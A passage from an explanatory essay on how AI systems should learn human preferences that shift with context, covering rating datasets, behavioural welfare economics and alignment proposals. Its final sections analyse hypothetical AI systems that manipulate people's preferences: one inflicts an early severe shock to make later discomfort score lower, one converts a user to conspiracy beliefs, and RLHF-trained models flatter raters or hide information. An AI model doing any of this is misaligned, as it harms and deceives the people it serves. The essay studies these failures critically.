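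The averages were much steadier, and the four models came out in the same order whether people scored them, ranked them or bid on them. One model had learned from each person's own ratings in 2023, another from everyone's pooled ratings, and a third had no training on PRISM. The fourth was given a written description of the person. Compared with the model without PRISM training, people would pay 43 cents a week more for the personally trained model and 22 cents a week less for the one given a description.

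Comparing personal with pooled training directly tests whether individual ratings contained anything lasting. The personally trained model scored 1.46 points higher out of 100. The gain is small, and on some of the other measures it could have been due to chance, but there should have been no gain if individual differences in the 2023 ratings were pure noise. The two models' opening answers were about equally long, which matters because each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that people would choose an opening answer by 1.57.

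### Does the last item change the next rating?

In the pain auction, people put a higher price on the same shock when it came among mild shocks than among severe ones. The equivalent in AI training would be a rater who scores the same answer 70 after a run of poor answers and 55 after a run of good ones. Ghafouri and colleagues don't test for this contrast effect, in which earlier items change the next score. They define a measure of order consistency, which checks whether a rater makes the same choice between two answers when their order is reversed, but they never apply it.

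If each rater in a dataset like PluriHarms had seen the requests in a recorded random order, researchers could test for contrast by checking whether people gave a request a lower harm score just after a very harmful one. With 100 people rating 150 requests each, 14,900 scores would come after another request. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 28 points around each request's average, and those averages have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error for the effect of changing the previous request from harmless to maximally harmful would be about 1.1 points, so the test should usually detect a shift of 3 points or more.

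Both datasets have features that may reduce context effects. Kirk and colleagues hid the scores in PRISM partly so that people wouldn't anchor on their earlier numbers. Li and colleagues gave raters an example for each end of the scale, a question about the weather for 0 and one about trafficking children for 100. In Parducci's range-frequency formula, fixing the ends should keep an item's position in the range steady, but its rank among recent items could still change, which would leave about half of the usual effect.

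PRISM also hints that people don't judge answers only by rank. Raters gave closer scores to two answers from the same model than to answers from different models. If they had cared only about which answer was better, the gap would have been the same in both cases.

Asking raters to choose between two answers should partly protect against contrast effects. If a brilliant earlier answer makes both of the next ones seem 5 points worse, the difference between them stays the same, and the rater makes the same choice. The protection fails if the earlier answer changes what the rater notices. After reading something very funny, she may give more weight to humour and switch her choice. The position of answers on the screen can also affect the choice, and Kirk and colleagues found that this bias was much stronger when a language model did the rating than when people did.

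### Training people to answer as the model assumes

Developers usually try to make their models of how people choose fit people better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead changed how people answer, to make the answers fit the model. Their participants compared short clips of a vehicle moving on a grid. The vehicle lost 1 point for every move, gained 1 for each coin and gained 50 for reaching a goal.

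Suppose one clip shows the vehicle moving two squares away from the goal and picking up a coin, for a total of −1. Another shows it moving two squares towards the goal, for a total of −2. A person who adds up the points in each clip will prefer the first. But the first clip leaves the vehicle four moves further from the goal than the second does, so even with the coin, the detour makes it 3 points worse off overall, and a person who judges how good the decisions were will prefer the direct route.

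With these differences, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that someone who adds up points will choose the coin 73 per cent of the time and someone who judges decisions will choose the direct route 95 per cent of the time, even though both want the same things from the game. A program that assumes the wrong decision rule could infer that the squares on the direct route are valuable in themselves.

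Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of getting people to use a particular rule. Participants followed the rule closely when shown the relevant totals, but a developer who could calculate those totals would already know the reward function. Training people to apply a rule also worked well, and changing only the wording of the question helped in some cases. In a follow-up, participants had to learn a rule in one task and apply it in another. For one of the rules, the training had no effect in the new task, and the researchers suspect that participants were too tired.

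These methods apply mainly to tasks with several steps. Developers who train a language model usually ask people to judge a single answer, and then the different rules mostly give the same result. The method is also harder to check for values than for games. The researchers knew what the coins and the goal in their game were worth, so they could check that more uniform answers led to a better estimate. Training pain bidders to offer 30 pence for every medium shock would make their bids perfectly consistent, but nobody could tell whether relief was worth 30 pence to any of them.

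Raters may also change their answers on purpose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Lauren Treiman and others in which people who believed they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the behaviour they thought it should have. Such a rater may be consistent, and her ratings may reflect something she cares about, but they won't show which answer she would have chosen for herself.

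## What an AI system should aim at when preferences shift

Suppose an AI system buys pain relief for the hypothetical volunteer who bid 20, 12, 40 and 24 pence in four situations, and relief costs 30 pence today. She would pay that in only one of the four situations, and the system can't tell from her bids which one reflects what she really wants.

Economists have the same difficulty with the gap between owners' and other people's prices for mugs. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment in which the median price was $7.12 for students selling a mug and $3.12 for students choosing between a mug and cash. Both groups could go home with the same things, so the gap looks irrational, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. In another of their examples, workers picked a snack for delivery a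 week later, and were more likely to pick something unhealthy in the late afternoon, when most people are hungry, than after lunch. The time of the choice is a poor reason to want a different snack next week, but this doesn't settle whether a worker should get an apple or a Mars bar.

Some choices can be judged by an outside standard. If two suppliers sell the same energy at different prices, a customer who picks the more expensive one has made a mistake. Nobody has a comparable standard for what relief from a shock is worth.

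Asking the volunteer which of her bids the system should go by may not help, as Bernheim and Rangel (2008) explain in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. Suppose someone orders a salad a day ahead but picks chips when lunch arrives. If she also decides which of these choices should count, she has to do so before lunch, at the same distance from the food as when she ordered the salad, so her decision can't neutrally settle whether people choose better at a distance. Asking her which of her decisions about her choices should count would only add another choice, made in another setting. Eventually somebody has to judge which circumstances to trust, and this is partly a judgement about values.

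### Keep what every context agrees on

Bernheim and Rangel's own proposal is to respect a person's choices where they agree and to accept the ambiguity where they don't. They write

x P* y

to mean that x is better for a person than y, and they apply it when she never chooses y while x is available. The volunteer would buy relief at 10 pence in all four situations, so relief is better for her than 10 pence. She would refuse it at 45 pence in all four, so she is better off keeping the 45 pence. Between 12 and 40 pence her choices conflict and the rule gives no verdict.

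An adviser who follows this rule can never recommend a series of switches that brings someone back to the option she started with, however erratic her choices are. Suppose the rule ranked a above b, b above c, and c above a. She would then never choose any of the three when the option ranked above it was available. But if we offered her all three, she would have to choose one, so the rule cannot produce this ranking. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any other rule that never overrules a person's choices ranks fewer pairs of options than theirs.

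The rule is most useful when context has little effect. Khaw and colleagues shifted people's bids for snacks by about 5 cents, so an AI system buying snacks would rarely lack guidance. If an arbitrary number greatly changed how much someone would pay, the rule would give no guidance for prices between the lower and higher amounts. Bernheim and Rangel show that the rule approaches ordinary welfare economics as such effects shrink.

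To apply Bernheim and Rangel's approach, someone has to decide what counts as context. They treat an arbitrary number as context but hunger as part of the person's real situation, because hunger changes what a meal does for her. One test they suggest is whether the condition would stay the same if somebody else made the choice. A car's color, for example, is not context under this test, because a red car is red whoever picks it.

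The effect of the volunteer's last shock is a harder case. If a mild shock makes the next ones hurt more, no matter who buys the relief, then relief after a mild shock is a different good from relief after a severe one. The range of prices without a verdict is then 20 to 40 pence after a mild shock and 12 to 24 pence after a severe one. If the last shock changes only how she prices the pain, as the brain scans tentatively suggest, the range is 12 to 40 pence after either.

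The main objection is that the rule may give too little guidance. A new context can remove a verdict but never add one, so a system that watched the volunteer for a year might see her refuse relief at 2 pence once and pay 90 pence for it another time. It would then know far more about her but have almost no advice left to give. Infante and colleagues call the basic rule rather unhelpful.

Bernheim and Rangel propose discarding choices that people made while misperceiving their options. For example, when American visitors to Britain step into the road after looking only to the left, their choice doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. Evidence other than the choices can also help identify such mistakes, such as learning that someone received written information in a dark room. This standard is stricter than filtering out raters because their scores look inconsistent, since it requires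 a reason to think that they misperceived their options. But the volunteer had felt the shock and knew how much money she had. Unless she misunderstood the auction, there is no reason to discard any of her bids, so this remedy doesn't settle whether the system should pay 30 pence.

### Correct the mistakes

Many behavioural economists go further and treat the inconsistency as a sign of error. They try to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. The program that Evans and colleagues wrote automates it by inferring that a diner may prefer other food despite choosing doughnuts.

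Infante and colleagues describe a medical example by Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers to a survey about risky treatments contradict one another. The doctor fits the answers to a model that allows for loss aversion and distorted probabilities, then removes both and uses what is left to choose the treatment.

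Suppose a treatment has an even chance of adding six years of good health or taking away four, and the patient's answers imply that he weighs losses twice as heavily as gains. By those weights, the treatment is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 × 4 = −1, so he would refuse it. Without the loss aversion, it is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, so the doctor goes ahead.

This is attractive if the survey confused the patient, but alarming if he dreads losing years more than he looks forward to gaining them. A doctor can't tell from the model which is true. Purification is much safer where people agree about the goal, as with the energy tariffs.

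Infante and colleagues object that the approach pictures a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists study the shell in detail, but they assume the inner agent is rational and never explain how it forms consistent preferences. The paper illustrates this with SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe's choice depends on how prominently the staff display the cream cake. Infante and colleagues ask whether SuperReasoner's choice would be different.

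With intelligence and memory, Joe could know what the cake contains and how the last one tasted. Self-control would help him stick to a decision. But if he has no settled view on whether the pleasure is worth the calories, none of these abilities gives him one. They also wouldn't give the volunteer a settled view on whether relief is worth 12 pence or 20.

Hausman questioned the criticism, and Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledged in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that he did not fully endorse the approach they had attacked. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a different defence. It distinguishes procedural rationality (how a person reasons) from structural rationality (whether her attitudes fit together), and argues that an economist who relies on structural rationality can purify preferences without supposing that anyone inside the person is doing the reasoning.

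That would answer the psychological objection, but the volunteer's problem remains, because her attitudes could fit together in several ways. She would be consistent whether she always paid 12 pence or always paid 40. An economist needs some further reason to pick one price.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents the difficulty as an impossibility result. It identifies four principles that economists have used to define welfare, and finds that current approaches differ mainly in which of two of these principles they use to infer welfare from behaviour. One is that the preferences that matter for welfare don't depend on context. The other is consumer sovereignty, roughly the idea that a person's own choices are the authority on what is good for her. A system that accepts all four of the volunteer's bids as authoritative has to accept four prices for relief, and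 to settle on a single price it has to overrule at least three of the bids.

### Build a utility function from the pieces

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's values, has proposed assembling a utility function from the many small judgements people make. His outline works roughly like this:

1. Collect a person's judgements that one outcome is better than another, or that some action was foolish or a mistake. Include her preferences about her own preferences, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes.
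2. Count only judgements that she makes, or would make, in reasonable situations. This excludes anything that someone could get her to say with drugs or brain surgery.
3. Give each judgement a weight that reflects how strongly she holds it, and adjust the weights to suit her preferences about her preferences.
4. Combine the results into one utility function, changing the method itself if she has strong views about how it should work.

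The volunteer bid 20 pence for relief after a mild shock and 12 pence after a severe one. If the two bids count equally, relief is worth their average, 16 pence. But if she believes that a severe shock shouldn't make her put up with more pain afterwards, and this belief triples the weight of her first bid, relief is worth 18 pence.

Adding up weighted preferences can sacrifice one of them entirely, so Armstrong would use a smoothed minimum to combine some of them. Suppose one future scores 9 for comfort and 1 for freedom, and another scores 4 for each. The first has the higher total, 10 against 8, but the second has the higher minimum, 4 against 1. A person who couldn't bear to lose comfort or freedom would probably prefer the second.

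The proposal doesn't require people to have fully formed preferences already. The theorem shows that some assumptions are unavoidable, so the proposal makes them explicit and takes as many as possible from the person whose preferences are being learned. Armstrong aims for an adequate result and doubts that a single best one exists.

Armstrong also admits that some of his choices are arbitrary and fears that the scheme could turn into a series of patches. One critic pointed out that many people have terrible preferences about their preferences. If there are objective moral truths, a machine that followed such people's wishes could make their errors permanent. Armstrong replied that he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences in those cases. Another critic thought the outline took the hardest steps for granted, such as working out how a person was picturing the world when she made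 a judgement, and doubted that people are reliable guides to resolving their own conflicts. For example, the volunteer's view that severe shocks shouldn't sway her might itself depend on when the experimenter asked.

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) thinks preferences are a poor definition of values because they leave out people's reasons. American law once held that a landowner also owned the air above the land, without limit. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. A machine that had learned only that people preferred unlimited ownership could not have predicted this change. If it had known why they wanted to own land, it might have realised that high-flying aircraft would barely interfere with what they wanted it for.

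Sotala proposes that values are concepts the brain has come to associate with reward, and that each carries a good or bad feeling that changes with context. Rats usually dislike very salty water, for example, but when they are short of salt they start to want it, even before they have tasted it in that state. It could be just as normal for the amount people will pay for pain relief to change with how much pain they have recently felt.

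On this view, a machine would first learn what a person finds rewarding and then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them. If two of her values conflicted, it would try to predict how she would resolve the conflict. Sotala borrows an example from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, in which someone torn about abortion thinks about the fetus and then about the woman, going back and forth until one side feels right.

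The outcome may depend on which side she considers first, or on which other dilemmas she has already settled. Sotala sees this as an opportunity for a machine to nudge people towards whichever values would be easiest to satisfy, as long as their present values allowed it. Much depends on that condition, because a machine that looks for easily satisfied people has an obvious reason to make them so. Sotala also accepts that his account is not specific enough to make new predictions. It could help explain why the volunteer's price changes, but it gives no reason for the system to act on one price over another.

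### Follow the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are the wrong target. They say that people construct preferences from deeper reasons and values, and that some values cannot be measured on a common scale, so a single reward function may fail to capture even one person's values. They would restrict reward learning to narrow tasks where people are willing to trade everything off on one scale. They also deny that a rational agent must maximise expected utility, which removes one of Armstrong's reasons for wanting a utility function.

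"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues that an AI system should follow standards that suit its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. A general assistant would aim to be a good assistant, while a system with a narrower job would follow the norms of that job.

We can see the appeal by imagining a person who buys relief on the volunteer's behalf. A conscientious buyer might ask her for a spending limit before the session, check with her before paying more than usual, and refuse to take advantage of a moment when she was frightened. He could do all this without knowing the true value of relief or deciding which of her four bids was right.

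The problem returns once the assistant has to use discretion. If the volunteer sets a limit of 50 pence and can't answer questions during the shocks, a good assistant still has to decide whether she would want relief at 30 pence. Her limit may also depend on context, since she might set a higher one after feeling a sample shock or hearing what other people allowed. The people who negotiate the norms could be just as sensitive to the wording of proposals. Norms for a role may still be steadier than prices, because people can debate them at leisure and revise them when they work badly, but researchers would have to test that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a broad review and research agenda, and don't claim a decisive argument for any one thesis.

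### When the system shapes the preferences

So far the system has only had to interpret the volunteer's preferences. If it also chooses what she experiences, it can change them.

Suppose a system runs her session and tries to minimise her discomfort, measured by what she would pay at each moment to avoid the pain. With the smaller endowment, a severe shock lowers what she would pay to avoid a medium one from 20 pence to 12. Suppose also that this effect lasts for the rest of the session, and that she would pay 30 pence to avoid a severe shock. Giving her one severe shock at the start then adds 30 pence to the system's measure of her discomfort and takes off 8 pence for every medium shock that follows. The total rises by 6 pence if three medium shocks follow but falls by 2 pence if four do, so with four to come the system gives her the severe shock.

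The system could do this without any ill will, and its measurements could be perfectly accurate. It has learned that hurting her early makes her easier to satisfy later.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general model of this problem. The reward for an action depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change both the world and θ. The designer has to decide which θ to use when scoring each action, and different choices can lead to opposite behaviour.

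The main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. At first he hates the idea and scores it at −100. Once he has seen them, he becomes a believer and scores each later one at 100. If leaving him alone scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories gives a total of 0 after two steps and 100 after three. A system that adds up Bob's score at each moment will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

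Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and the change from one to the other can't be reversed. If the system can earn a higher average reward after changing the person than it could without changing her, influencing her earns the most reward over a long enough period.

Having the system plan less far ahead would protect Bob, but it can make other kinds of influence worse. Clickbait attracts attention immediately but reduces trust over time, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may learn to avoid it.

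### Eight ways to score a person who changes

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences should count.

| Rule | Whose preferences score each moment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at that moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Ignores everything she wanted before the system changed her |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
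| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on them, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at that moment, but the system must not alter how they develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
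| Unanimous | Every set she could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

A system scored by a person's initial preferences gains nothing by making that person easier to please. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy content, and if he later changes his mind, it will try to convert him back. Scoring this way can also push people away from their original preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate the life if he became one. A system that serves his first ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he becomes.

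Carroll and colleagues think current methods resemble some of the riskier rules. They see recommender systems that learn from clicks as close to the real-time rule, and they compare standard RLHF with the final rule because raters judge an answer after reading it. A model can then raise its score by flattering the rater or hiding information, as well as by giving a better answer. These comparisons are approximate, since most raters see only a short exchange, but they fit the flattery researchers have observed in language models.

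The unanimous rule, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, permits a plan π only if

expected reward of π ≥ expected reward of doing nothing, for every θ the person could come to have.

Among the plans that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for any θ without making it worse for another. This allows influence that every version of the person would welcome, or at least not mind.

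If we treat the volunteer's four situations as four states of mind, the unanimous rule gives almost the same answers as Bernheim and Rangel's. The system may buy relief at 10 pence, because she would approve in all four, but not at 30, because in three of them she would rather keep the money. Bernheim and Rangel leave the 30 pence case open. Under the unanimous rule, the system doesn't buy, and the volunteer sits through 15 shocks that she might have paid 40 pence to avoid. Inaction is a cautious default only when it does little harm. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it can also be hard to define. A news feed, for instance, has to show its readers something.

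"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight rules for what an AI system should aim at when preferences change, and concludes that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Its examples are small and invented, so they prove that each rule can fail without showing how often it would. The examples also assume that the designer knows every reward function a person might have and how the system's actions would change it. Real designers would have to learn all this from choices and ratings. Better data alone wouldn't remove the trade-off, because it arises even when the designer has this knowledge.

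The mathematics also doesn't separate good influence from bad. Bob's numbers could be the same if the system were encouraging him to take exercise classes that he dreaded at first and came to love. Most people would be much happier about that change.

Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose preferences change even though they have no theory of how to do it. They also suggest letting a reward function score changes in preferences directly, which their model doesn't yet allow. The volunteer could then say before the session that she doesn't want a severe shock just to make the later ones seem mild, and the system would have to weigh that against the 2 pence it would save.
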